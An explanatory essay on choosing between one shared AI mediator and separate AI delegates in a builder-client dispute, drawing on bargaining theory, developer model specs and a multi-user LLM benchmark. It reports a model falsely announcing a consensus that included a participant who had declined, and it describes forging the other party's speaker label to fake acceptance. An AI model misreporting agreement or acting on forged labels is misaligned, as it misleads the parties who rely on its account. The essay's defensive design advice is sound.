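# One Shared AI Mediator or a Separate AI Delegate for Each Party to a Dispute

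## Disputes, neutral parties and whom an AI works for

People in a dispute can share one AI model that talks to both of them, or each can use a model of their own. People have long had a similar choice among human helpers. In mediation, a neutral mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In negotiation through representatives, each party sends someone to bargain for it, such as a lawyer or a union official, and that person owes loyalty only to that party. In arbitration, a neutral arbitrator hears both sides and then rules. The parties promise beforehand to accept the ruling, and courts in most countries will enforce it.

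Mediators often meet with the parties separately as well as together. A private meeting with one party is called a caucus. The mediator normally keeps what a party says in a caucus confidential unless that party agrees to let the mediator share it.

AI systems can take on several of these jobs. Jared Curhan of the MIT Sloan School of Management and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University describe four seats an AI can take at the negotiating table: in front of a party, beside it, behind it, or between the two sides (MIT Sloan, *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, 2026). An AI in front is a delegate, which negotiates for one party and has authority to make or accept offers. An AI beside or behind a party is an adviser, which counsels that party privately and leaves every move to the person. An AI between the sides is a shared mediator. Curhan and Gratch argue that the seats differ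 in how much authority the AI holds and in the risks they pose to accountability, fairness and human agency.

### Ravi, Dana and the £10,000 bill

Ravi, a builder, has billed Dana £10,000 for work on her house. Dana disputes the bill, and some of the tiling is unfinished. Ravi would settle for as little as £5,500 and Dana would pay as much as £7,500, but neither knows the other's limit. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. A reservation value depends on what a party expects if the talks fail. Ravi, for example, has to consider court fees, lost working days and the chance that a judge finds fault with his work. If Dana knew Ravi's figure, she could offer £5,500 and wait, which is why people usually keep theirs secret.

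Any price between £5,500 and £7,500 leaves both of them better off than no agreement. At £6,000, Ravi gets £500 more than his minimum and Dana pays £1,500 less than her maximum. At £7,000, Ravi gets £1,500 more than his minimum and Dana pays £500 less than her maximum. Both pairs of amounts add up to £2,000, which is the joint gain from settling the bill, meaning the total benefit to both parties from an agreement compared with having none. Haggling over the price changes each party's share of the joint gain but not its total.

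Finishing the tiling early, however, is worth £1,500 to Dana and costs Ravi £400, so including it in the deal raises the possible joint gain by £1,100, from £2,000 to £3,100. Ravi then needs at least £5,900, and Dana would pay up to £9,000. A price of £8,000, which Dana would refuse for the bill alone, leaves her £1,000 better off and Ravi £2,100 better off.

To find that deal, somebody has to learn that Dana is in a hurry and that finishing early would cost Ravi only £400. Neither has much reason to volunteer this. Ravi would weaken his case for charging £1,500, and Dana would encourage him to ask for that much. A helper who hears both facts can put them together, which is much of a good mediator's job, but that helper then holds information that could hurt either party.

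### Whom a chat model works for

A principal is a person whose instructions an AI follows and whose interests it should serve. When Dana alone asks a chatbot how to answer Ravi's bill, Dana is the principal and Ravi is her counterparty, the person on the other side. When Ravi and Dana type into the same conversation, it is unclear who the principal is, because the AI has two users who disagree and no rule for whose wishes count.

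Part of the trouble is the chat format. A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, the roles are system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) and tool. The user role covers input from end users and is also a catch-all for other data. None of these roles distinguishes one user from another. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found the same limit in the interfaces of all the models they tested, so they had to put everyone's requests into one user message with the names attached as text. A label such as "Ravi" in front of a sentence is then part of the user's text and has no special standing.

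Training points the same way. Developers first train a model on example conversations, each with one user and one good reply. They then usually collect people's preferences between pairs of replies and fit a reward function to them, a formula that scores how good a reply is. As Yang and colleagues set it out, the fitting maximises the average of

log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the reply people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The effect is to push the score of preferred replies above the score of rejected ones. The function r takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number. It has no place for the question "better for whom?" If a reply pleases Ravi and harms Dana, the two effects have to end up in one score, and the training data, collected from single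 users, give little guidance on how to combine them.

To serve several principals, Yang and colleagues propose that the AI choose the action that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's benefits, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ and so on, within whatever rules apply about authority and privacy. The weights come from outside the model. That requirement is harder to meet than it looks, as Ravi and Dana's numbers show. Let p be the price for the bill alone. Ravi's benefit is p − 5,500 and Dana's is 7,500 − p, so the AI maximises

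w_R (p − 5,500) + w_D (7,500 − p)

With equal weights, the total is £2,000 times the common weight at every price, so £5,600 and £7,400 score the same. Slightly more weight on Ravi moves the best price to £7,500, the most Dana will pay, and slightly more on Dana moves it to £5,500. Equal weights do favour early tiling, since it adds £1,100 whoever gets the money, but they don't determine how to divide the gain. A different kind of rule can, such as the mathematician John Nash's 1950 proposal that bargainers maximise the product of their gains, which here gives £6,500 for the bill alone and £7,450 with early tiling. But someone has to choose that rule, and Ravi and Dana don't agree to one merely by starting a chat.

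Current models can often follow a ranking of users when someone supplies it, although Yang and colleagues found that conflict between users lowered accuracy for nearly all the models they tested. Each of their tests had a clear answer, set by a rule such as that the chief executive outranks the engineer or that only the personnel director may see the salaries. They left the general problem of weighing people's preferences to future work, and a dispute between a builder and his client is a problem of that kind. They suggest that without a rule, a model may favour the more assertive wording or the more dominant story. They did not measure this, but it would matter a good deal if Ravi is used to chasing unpaid bills and writes more assertively than Dana.

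Developers' published instructions to their models settle some conflicts between people but are awkward to apply to disputes between parties who share an AI. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, an instruction from a higher role overrides one from a lower role, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. The second rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, but applied literally to two disputants who share the user role, it favours whoever typed last. If Ravi asks for a draft at £8,000 and Dana then asks for £6,000, Dana's request stands until Ravi writes again. A sensible model may well notice that two people are speaking, but the rule includes no way to rank them. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five underlying values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.

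Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays more attention to people who are present without being principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document the company uses to train the models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build services on Claude) and users. Which kind someone is depends on their role in the conversation. Everyone else is a non-principal, including a person whose words Claude interprets at someone else's request and an AI agent that bargains for the other side, even if that agent is a second copy of Claude.

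Even though the other party in a negotiation is a non-principal, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward them "but without representing their interests". Claude should treat instructions in a non-principal's email as information about the situation and should not obey them. It should be courteous to another side's AI agent if that agent is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns adversarial. If Dana uses Claude to negotiate with Ravi, Claude should not lie to him about the state of the tiling, but it has no duty to tell him that he could get £1,000 more by holding out.

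This guidance fits a delegate well. It fits a shared mediator less well, because Ravi and Dana are then both users and neither is "the other party". When an operator and a user conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the operator unless that means, for example, actively harming the user, but this rule does not rank two users against each other. The company acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous and expects to give more detailed guidance on such settings. Until then, a firm that builds a mediation service can fill much of the gap through its instructions to the AI. It can state that both parties have equal standing and that neither can cancel the other's requests, and it can specify how the AI should propose dividing the gain. Otherwise, the model will have to decide these things during a dispute.

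### Four ways to arrange the help

The four main arrangements differ in where information flows and in who keeps control of the terms.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Whom the AI serves | Who drafts the terms | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Both parties see every message and every reply | Both parties at once, as a shared mediator | The AI, in front of both parties, who can ask for changes | Either party |
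| Private caucuses | Each party sees only its own session; the AI may see both | Both parties, one session at a time | The AI, from what each party lets it use | Either party |
| Separate input collection | Each party sees its own statement and the draft; the system sees all the statements | Both parties, under one drafting rule | The system, as a single proposal | Either party |
| One delegate per party | Each delegate sees its own party's instructions and the other side's offers | One party each | The two delegates, through offers and counter-offers | Each party, or its delegate within the authority it holds |

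In separate input collection, Ravi and Dana each state their position alone, and a system then drafts one proposal from both statements. In the caucus arrangement, the AI may be one model with access to both sessions or two instances of the same model that share no conversation or memory. Two separate instances cannot accidentally pass Dana's limit to Ravi, but they also cannot detect that the early tiling is a small concession for him and valuable to her until someone brings both facts together.

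Only the last arrangement, a separate delegate for each party, removes the ambiguity about who the principal is. A delegate has one user, the situation its format and training are designed for, and if it stays loyal there is no doubt about whose wishes count. With private sessions and separate statements, each party also talks to the AI alone, but someone must eventually write a single text with one price in it, and that writer, human or AI, must weigh Ravi's wishes against Dana's. These designs postpone the question to the drafting stage, where the parties may find it harder to see how the system answered it. Delegates avoid this problem, but neither is responsible for the agreement as a whole, and each has a reason to hide the facts that would reveal the £1,100.

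Either arrangement can also weaken a party's right to refuse a settlement. If Ravi and Dana promise in advance to accept whatever the AI drafts, they have set up something close to an arbitration, even if the product is called a mediator. A delegate with authority to accept offers raises a milder version of the same problem, because Dana has to set her limits before the talks. If she forgets to say in her instructions that she cannot pay before March, her delegate may commit her to paying in February.

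### Two standards of fairness

People who call one of these arrangements unfair may mean that it treats the parties unequally or that it leads to an unbalanced outcome. Equal treatment requires giving both parties the same chance to speak, the same information and the same rules. A balanced outcome requires dividing the joint gain about evenly, measuring each party's share from their own reservation value. For the bill alone, a balanced price is £6,500, which gives each party a gain of £1,000. With early tiling, it is £7,450, and each gains £1,550.

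An arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a mediator asks both parties for an opening figure, gives them equal time to explain it, and proposes the midpoint. Ravi opens with his bill, £10,000. Dana, who dislikes haggling, opens with £5,000. The midpoint is £7,500, exactly her limit, so Ravi gets the whole £2,000 and Dana gets none of it, even though the mediator treated them identically. To reach £6,500 by the same method, Dana would have had to open with £3,000, and a mediator who privately advised her to do so would be helping one side against the other. Conversely, a system that somehow knew both limits could announce £6,500 without letting Dana describe the crooked tiles.

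Process is much easier to check than outcome, because anyone with the transcript can count turns and compare questions. Checking the outcome requires the parties' true reservation values, which nobody knows outside an experiment. A mediator who asks for them gives both parties a reason for strategic misreporting, which means giving a false account of one's limits or needs to obtain better terms. If Ravi would accept £5,500 but says he cannot go below £7,000, and Dana truthfully says her limit is £7,500, an even split of the apparent £500 gain puts the settlement at £7,250. Ravi then gets £1,750 of the real £2,000 gain.

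A balanced outcome also has little to do with what Dana owes. Ravi may be willing to take £5,500 only because he has to pay his suppliers this month. If he had savings and could honestly hold out for £7,000, the balanced price would be £7,250, which is £750 more for the same work. Splitting the difference between reservation values therefore lets each party's weak bargaining position affect the price.

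## Deciding which information each side must be able to keep private

Ravi might tell a mediator that he has to pay his suppliers this month if he trusted it not to tell Dana. So before anyone picks a model or writes its instructions, somebody has to decide what each party can tell the AI without the other party learning it. Economists and political scientists have studied a simplified version of this question. They imagine a mediator with no money, no power and usually no information of its own, and ask whether confidentiality alone can prevent conflicts. They have found that the answer depends on what the secret is about.

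### A mediator who hides weakness

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two players who contest a pie of size 1. The model was meant for wars, but it also fits a dispute that may end in court. Each player is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows only their own strength. For Ravi and Dana, strength could be the quality of their evidence, such as dated photographs of the tiling or a surveyor's report.

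If the players fight, the pie shrinks to θ. Two equally matched players get θ/2 each. When a strong player fights a weak one, the strong player gets pθ and the weak one gets (1 − p)θ, where p is now a share rather than a price. Hörner and colleagues focus on cases where pθ is more than half the original pie, because a strong player who knew the opponent was weak would then rather fight than split the pie evenly.

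Each player privately tells the mediator "strong" or "weak", truthfully or not. The mediator then follows a rule that both players know in advance to either recommend a split or walk away. If the mediator recommends a split, each player accepts or refuses it. Conflict occurs if either player refuses or the mediator walks away. The mediator aims to make conflict as rare as possible.

Such a mediator could follow countless rules, including ones under which people lie. The economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle narrows the search. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. Myerson showed that a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium, under any communication scheme, with a simple scheme in which everyone privately reports the truth, receives a recommendation and follows it. If Ravi would have exaggerated under the old scheme, the new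 mediator takes his honest report and exaggerates it in the same way for him, so he gains nothing by exaggerating it himself. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) points out one consequence, which is that the best result with a trusted mediator is never worse than the best result of direct talk, though whether it is better has to be worked out case by case.

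With θ = 0.8, p = 0.9, q = 0.6 and a pie of 100 points, a fight destroys 20 points. A strong player gets 72 points from fighting a weak one and 40 from fighting another strong one. A weak player gets 8 against a strong opponent and 40 against a weak one. A strong player who knows nothing about the opponent expects 0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 40 = 52.8 points from fighting, so they refuse 50. If no information changes hands, the best proposal gives 72 points to one particular player, whatever their strength, and 28 to the other. The player offered 28 refuses when strong, so 60% of disputes end in conflict.

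For these numbers, the best mediator uses the following rule:

- If both players say they are weak, it proposes 50–50.
- If one says strong and the other weak, it proposes 50–50 with probability m, and otherwise 72–28 in favour of the strong player.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50–50 with probability s, and otherwise walks away.

Two constraints limit m and s. The truth-telling constraint requires that a weak player expect at least as much from admitting weakness (on the left) as from claiming strength (on the right):

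(1 − q)·½ + q[m·½ + (1 − m)(1 − pθ)] ≥ (1 − q)[m·½ + (1 − m)pθ] + q[s·½ + (1 − s)(1 − p)θ]

Falsely claiming to be strong can raise a side's result from 50 points to 72 if the opponent is weak. But the lie is dangerous if the opponent is strong, because two claims of strength often lead to a fight, which leaves the liar with 8 points. With the numbers filled in, the constraint becomes 0.252s ≤ 0.032 + 0.22m.

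The participation constraint requires that a strong player be willing to accept whatever the mediator recommends. An offer of 72 is safe, since fighting a weak opponent yields no more. An offer of 50 could come with a weak opponent or a strong one. If w is the chance that the opponent is weak, given that the offer is 50, the constraint is

½ ≥ w·pθ + (1 − w)·θ/2, where w = (1 − q)m / [(1 − q)m + qs]

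Here it holds as long as w is at most 31.25%, which means m can be at most 0.682 times s. Conflict is rarest when s is as large as both constraints allow, at s = 0.314 and m = 0.214. Then the only pairs who fight are strong ones whose mediator walks away, which make up 0.36 × 0.686, or 24.7%, of all disputes.

If the players instead announce their strength to each other, a strong player who hears "weak" will never settle for 50, so m has to be zero. The truth-telling constraint then reduces to 0.252s ≤ 0.032, which puts s at 0.127. Two strong players now fight 87% of the time, compared with 69% under the mediator, and conflict rises to 31.4% of all disputes. Even this figure assumes that the players obey a public lottery that decides whether their talks break down.

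The gain comes from m, the occasions when the mediator proposes an even split to a strong player without revealing that the opponent is weak. A weak player loses less by admitting weakness if the mediator sometimes keeps the admission hidden. Weak players then need less deterrence from lying, so the mediator can walk away less often. The mediator never lies to the strong player, who knows the rule and, when offered 50, correctly lowers the estimated chance that the opponent is weak from 40% to 31%. At 31%, fighting is worth exactly 50 to the strong player.

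Hörner and colleagues also found that an arbitrator who can enforce a ruling could do no better than a mediator. With these numbers, the arbitrator would order a split of about 67–33 between a strong and a weak player. A mediator could not propose that split openly, because the strong player would hold out for 72. But the mediator's mixture of 72s and 50s gives the strong player the same share on average.

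However, with θ and p as above, the mediator beats truthful direct talk only if q is between about 52% and 69%. Below that range the two do equally well, and above it strong opponents are so common that everyone accepts an even split without help. Only weak players benefit. By the same formulas, switching from direct talk to the mediator raises a weak player's expected points from 36.8 to 39.6 but lowers a strong player's from 53.6 to 52.8. Someone who is sure of their case therefore has a slight reason to refuse a confidential mediator, although both players would prefer one if they had to choose before learning how strong they were.

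When both players are strong, the scheme requires the mediator to quit more than two times in three, even though it knows that each would rather have 50 points than fight for 40. If it always proposed 50–50 instead, a weak player could claim to be strong at no risk, and the reports would become worthless. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk between the players.

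### Secrets about costs and secrets about strength

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, both sides know who is likely to win, but each keeps secret how much a fight would hurt it.

To illustrate their leading example, suppose each country has an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100. War would cost the first country 10 and the second either 10 or 50, with equal probability. Only the second country knows its own cost. The first country makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If it demands 60, the second always agrees. If it demands 100, the second agrees only when its cost is 50. Demanding 100 therefore earns the first country ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70 on average, with a 50% risk of war.

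Talking doesn't help, because a country with high costs would gain 40 by pretending they were low. Talking through a mediator doesn't help either. If the mediator's message depends on the second country's cost, that country has the same reason to pretend. If it doesn't, the first country learns nothing and still demands 100.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds generally when the private information is about costs and either side can refuse a settlement. The parties can reach any outcome by direct talk that they could reach through a mediator, whatever the mediator's bias and however many private meetings it holds. The proof also shows how two distrustful parties can replace the mediator's lottery. They simultaneously announce one number each, between 0 and 1, and keep only the fractional part of the sum. If either number is random, so is the result, and neither party can rig it alone.

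The two models differ in whose prospects the secret affects. If Dana learns that Ravi cannot afford to lose working days to a court case, she may bargain harder, but a judge is no more likely to rule for her. If she learns that he has lost his photographs, her own chances in court improve. While she is unsure about the photographs, she may therefore accept a settlement that she would reject if she knew the truth. Being unsure about his working days cannot have this effect, because she already knows what going to court is worth to her. Ravi's reservation value of £5,500 depends on both kinds of fact, and a mediator who asks only for the figure can't separate them.

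Fey and Ramsay's result does not hold when the mediator has independent information. In their example, a neutral mediator who could observe the second country's costs and report them truthfully would prevent war. They cite an analysis of international mediation by the political scientist Burcu Savun, which predicted a 1.4% chance of success for mediators with no independent information and 39.7% for those with a lot. This is a correlation among states in crisis, and well-informed mediators probably differ from others in many ways, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much a mediator's information would help in a tiling dispute.

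A mediator may not improve on direct talk, even when one side has a secret that matters to both. Arieli and colleagues studied games in which one party has all the information and the other only has to act. If the second party has two options, a mediator cannot improve on the best result either party could get by talking directly. With three options, a mediator can help both parties in some games. Suppose Ravi alone knows whether the waterproofing under the tiles is sound, and Dana can only pay the bill or refuse. A mediator can't add much to what he could tell her directly. If she could also pay part of the bill until an inspection, a mediator might be able to improve the result.

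Recent work also shows that a private channel can make honest reports possible in some cases where the facts concern only the party who holds them. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), Dai and Merotto study competing firms that each report a private fact to a mediator, get a private recommendation and then choose an action such as a price. In their model, when one firm raises its price, the others want to raise theirs too. Suppose a private fact t changes a firm's preferred price by φt, and changes what the firm gains from each unit increase in its rivals' prices by (ρφ + ψ)t. Here ρ measures how strongly one price responds to another, and ψ is the fact's direct effect on how much the firm cares about its rivals' prices. If φ and ρφ + ψ have opposite signs, no mediator can get useful information from the firms.

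Private production costs fall into this category, with φ = ½ and ρφ + ψ = −ρ/2, so the mediator cannot get honest reports. A low-cost firm earns more on each extra customer, so it gains the most when rivals charge more, and it would claim high costs to make them do so. With private information about demand, φ = 1 and ρφ + ψ = ρ, and honest reports become possible if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator then rewards honesty with information, sometimes telling the firms when all of them have reported low demand. A firm that admits low demand can therefore learn something about its rivals, which makes up for the lower prices they will charge. In a public exchange, every firm hears the same messages whatever it reports, so honesty earns no such reward. Dai and Merotto show that public talk between these firms conveys no information as long as their prices stay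 above cost.

The paper also covers firms that agree to give the mediator access to their data before they know what the data will show. Such an agreement can be worth making even when no firm would report its data truthfully after seeing it. The firms may gain at their customers' expense. One of the paper's motivating examples is RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents.

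### A laboratory test

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had people play the strong-and-weak game for money. They ran 12 sessions of 12 participants each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of strangers bargained over 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they fought. A strong player who fought a weak one took all 70. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half.

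Everyone played three versions. In direct talk, the two players sent each other a message ("strong", "weak" or silence) and then made demands. In computer mediation, they sent the message privately to a program that followed the theoretically best rule, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. In human mediation, another participant replaced the program, with no announced rule. If everyone told the truth and accepted the program's proposals, 87.5% of pairs would settle in the one-in-two sessions and 77.8% in the others.

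| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who said so (one in two strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who said so (one in three strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Pairs who settled (one in two strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Pairs who settled (one in three strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Confidentiality made people much more honest, but it did not produce more settlements. The computer led to about as many settlements as direct talk, and the human mediators led to slightly fewer.

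Part of the shortfall arose because some weak players still claimed to be strong, which triggered the program's rule for walking away. More surprisingly, in the one-in-two sessions, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered.

Casella and colleagues trace these refusals to a fragility in the theory. Under the best rule, if everyone is truthful, a strong player offered 50 has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent, and so expects exactly the same amount from fighting (3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50). Once a few weak players claim to be strong, some of the apparently strong opponents are really weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. They prove that any amount of lying makes it optimal for honest strong players to refuse every even split. In theory, the settlement rate then drops abruptly. Participants accepted nearly 60% of these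 offers, more than the theory predicts once people lie, but far fewer than the plan required.

Participants also lost little by making mistakes. In the one-in-two sessions, 93% of those playing as strong and 64% of those playing as weak lost less than 5% compared with their best possible response to how the others played. Most therefore had little reason to learn to play better, even though these small mistakes together led to many conflicts.

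The paper suggests redesigning the rule so that honest behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. It calculates that, in the one-in-two case, a rule that never hides a weak opponent would settle 80% of disputes in theory, compared with 87.5%, but would still work if there were a little lying. The paper did not test that rule. In the one-in-three sessions, however, the program already hid nothing and settled only 46% of disputes, compared with the theoretical 77.8%. Making honesty clearly better may therefore help, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

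In the one-in-two sessions, when both sides claimed to be strong, the human mediators walked away 36% of the time and the program 50% of the time. The human mediators changed partners every round, so they could not build a reputation for walking away.

### Choosing the channels

In a shared chat, Dana reads everything Ravi types. The AI can be tactful, but it can't hide a weakness he has already revealed, so in the strong-and-weak model it is no better placed than a chairperson at direct talks. Two delegates who message each other are in the same position, because anything one tells the other has reached the other side. In the worked example, losing a confidential go-between raises the rate of conflict from about 25% to 31%. Delegates can exchange far more messages than in the simple talks that Hörner and colleagues analysed, which could in principle recover some of the difference. But when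 Hörner and colleagues checked richer exchanges, the mediator still did better.

Some facts need more protection than others, so a designer can go through what the parties are likely to say and ask what would happen if the other side learned it. Facts that would change the other side's prospects if talks fail, such as Ravi's lost photographs, most need a private channel. For facts that bear only on a party's own costs, such as Ravi's lost working days, Fey and Ramsay's result implies that a go-between prevents no more conflicts than direct talk could. Ravi may still want privacy so that Dana cannot use those costs to pressure him, but the designer should expect him to distort the truth somewhat even in private. The problem gets worse if the system picks the midpoint between the limits the two parties state.

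The AI doesn't need to rely on anyone's word for facts it can check. Ravi and Dana could agree in their original contract to let the AI see the time sheets and site photographs if they have a dispute. Dai and Merotto's comparison suggests agreeing to this early, before either party knows whom the records will favour.

None of these models fits early tiling, because they are about dividing or fighting over something, or about setting prices. The parties may not yet know what such a trade is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between private meetings, proposing terms and helping each party discover what a settlement is worth to them. It shows that this process can always reach an efficient settlement, one that leaves no joint gain unused, whereas a single round of mediation cannot. This favours private sessions that the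 AI can reopen over a form that each party fills in once.

A private channel also fails if the proposals reveal the secret. In the worked example, a strong player who is offered 72 can infer that the opponent has admitted weakness, even though the mediator has repeated nothing. Anyone reviewing such a system should check what Dana could infer from each proposal, as well as whether the AI quoted Ravi. The proposals also have to depend on both reports, so some component must read both, even when separate instances hold the two sessions. That component could be a small program that outputs only a proposed split.

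Committing to end the talks is easier with software than with a person, because the operator can publish the rule and have a program run the lottery. An ordinary chat model provides no such commitment if Ravi can reopen the talks by asking for one more proposal, so the operator has to enforce the stopping rule outside the conversation, where neither party can argue with it. Many operators will be reluctant to offer a service that randomly ends talks between two people who would both have accepted an even split. They can leave out the random stopping, but then they should give little weight to what either party says about the strength of their own case.

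## Running one AI mediator in a shared conversation

In a shared conversation, Ravi and Dana can't message the mediator privately, but each can read everything the other tells it and everything it replies. If Ravi writes that he finished the tiling, Dana can object in her next message. Neither has to wonder whether the mediator is telling the other something different. A shared conversation is also the easiest arrangement to build, since it needs only one chat window, one model and a page of instructions.

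### Setting up the chat

Because current chat formats have one role for all users, the application has to put both parties' words in a single user message. After the first round, that message might read "Ravi: I want £10,000. Dana: I offer £6,000." Yang and colleagues tried identifying each speaker with a phrase such as "Ravi says", a name and a colon, or XML tags, which mark where each person's text begins and ends. The choice made little difference to the scores in their access-control tests.

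It matters more who writes the speaker labels. If Dana added a line to her own message that began with Ravi's name and accepted £6,000, the model could recognise the forgery only from context. The application should therefore take each name from the person's login and remove any text in a message that imitates a label.

The mediator also needs a goal. The weighted sum of benefits that Yang and colleagues propose requires someone to set the weights, and nobody has done that for a builder and his client. Neither outranks the other, and their contract probably doesn't say who should benefit from early tiling. A shared mediator can avoid choosing the weights if it only makes proposals and both parties have to accept them. It still influences the result through its questions and its first proposal, so the procedure needs care.

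Published work on AI mediators offers several models to copy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, use five stages adapted from a Harvard handbook: background, opening statements, a first proposal, bargaining and closure. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, work from a list of 13 kinds of intervention in a guide by Canada's Department of Justice, such as narrowing the issues or shifting attention from the past to the future. A procedure for Ravi and Dana that combines these could run as follows:

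1. The mediator explains that it works for both parties equally, that both can see everything, and that either can refuse any proposal.
2. Each party makes an opening statement of about the same length. The application holds back the first statement until it has both.
3. The mediator restates each side's account, and each party corrects the version of their own.
4. Before anyone makes an offer, the mediator asks both parties the same questions about what they need, such as deadlines, cash flow and what they will do if the talks fail.
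5. The mediator proposes complete packages, preferably two at a time, and the parties amend them.
6. Each party accepts the final text from their own account. The application records the acceptances and does not rely on the model's statement that the parties agree.

Removing any one of Chen and colleagues' five stages made the simulated mediations noticeably worse, while allowing more rounds of bargaining helped only slightly. The last step in the list guards against a mistake that Yang and colleagues saw in a scheduling test. Llama-3-70B, an older open model, proposed a meeting on Wednesday at 10:30. One required participant replied that he could not come because of critical system maintenance. The model then announced a consensus on that time and listed him as an attendee.

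### Why the mediator should not start from the demands

Suppose the mediator skips the questions about needs and proposes £8,000, halfway between Ravi's £10,000 and Dana's £6,000. Dana's limit for the bill alone is £7,500, so she has to refuse. The talks may end there, even though any price from £5,500 to £7,500 would suit both.

The midpoint between Ravi's and Dana's opening figures is £8,000, which is above that range of £5,500 to £7,500. Splitting the difference usually rewards a high demand, but here Ravi's demand has pushed the proposal above what Dana will pay.

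If the mediator first learns that Dana wants the tiling done early, it can add that to the deal, and £8,000 becomes a price she can accept. Ravi would still get about two-thirds of the joint gain, largely because his high opening demand raised the price.

In an open chat, though, both parties have reason to keep quiet about early tiling. A mediator can partly solve this by asking them to choose between two packages, such as £6,500 with the tiling done whenever Ravi is free and £7,400 with the tiling done in two weeks. Finishing early costs Ravi £400 and is worth £1,500 to Dana, so both will prefer the second package if the extra charge is between those two figures. The mediator can guess an extra charge of £900, which is in that range, without knowing either figure. Ravi then gains £1,500 and Dana £1,600, compared with £1,000 each from the first package.

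If Dana answers before Ravi and chooses the second package, Ravi learns that she values an early finish at more than £900 and may ask for a larger extra charge. The application can reduce this problem by showing both answers at the same time.

### Can the model keep the parties straight?

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks. In the first, 2 to 10 users gave instructions, and the model had to decide which to follow based on each user's authority, then carry them out. The score for these decisions, F₁, is twice the number of valid instructions the model accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number that were valid. It falls when the model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. In the second task, the model controlled access to confidential material and had to serve authorised users while turning others away, including some who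 lied about their authority. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F₁) | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
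| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |

The models carried out users' instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted, but the size of the drop varied. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible instructions to 86.8% with conflicting ones, while GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%.

Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. This matters less in a purely shared chat, where Ravi and Dana have already read every message and the mediator has nothing to leak. It becomes important if the operator gives the mediator confidential documents or lets it hold private sessions.

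Scheduling was the hardest of the three tasks and is the closest to mediation, because the model has to find one outcome that several people can accept. Yang and colleagues reran it on four models with the same people and calendars, but had a single organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by between 15 and 32 percentage points. When participants disclosed their availability at the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94%. The constraints had not changed, so much of the original difficulty came from keeping track of several speakers. A mediator that confuses Dana's deadline with Ravi's will propose bad terms even if it favours neither side, which is a good reason to have it restate both accounts and ask for corrections.

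Status may also influence models. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with the most junior job titles and told the model to ignore the titles. Three of the four models did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A mediator could similarly favor a party who signs every message "Managing Director" over one who signs with a first name.

Writing clear rules into the mediator's instructions can make one model more accurate and another less. Yang and colleagues added a verified list of who everyone was and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini were within the margin of error. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules better, but an operator should test its instructions on the model it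 plans to use.

### A live dispute over a basketball jersey

The benchmark uses simulated people and tasks with right answers. To study how a mediator affects people who are actually annoyed, researchers have used a role-played dispute called KODIS. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologises.

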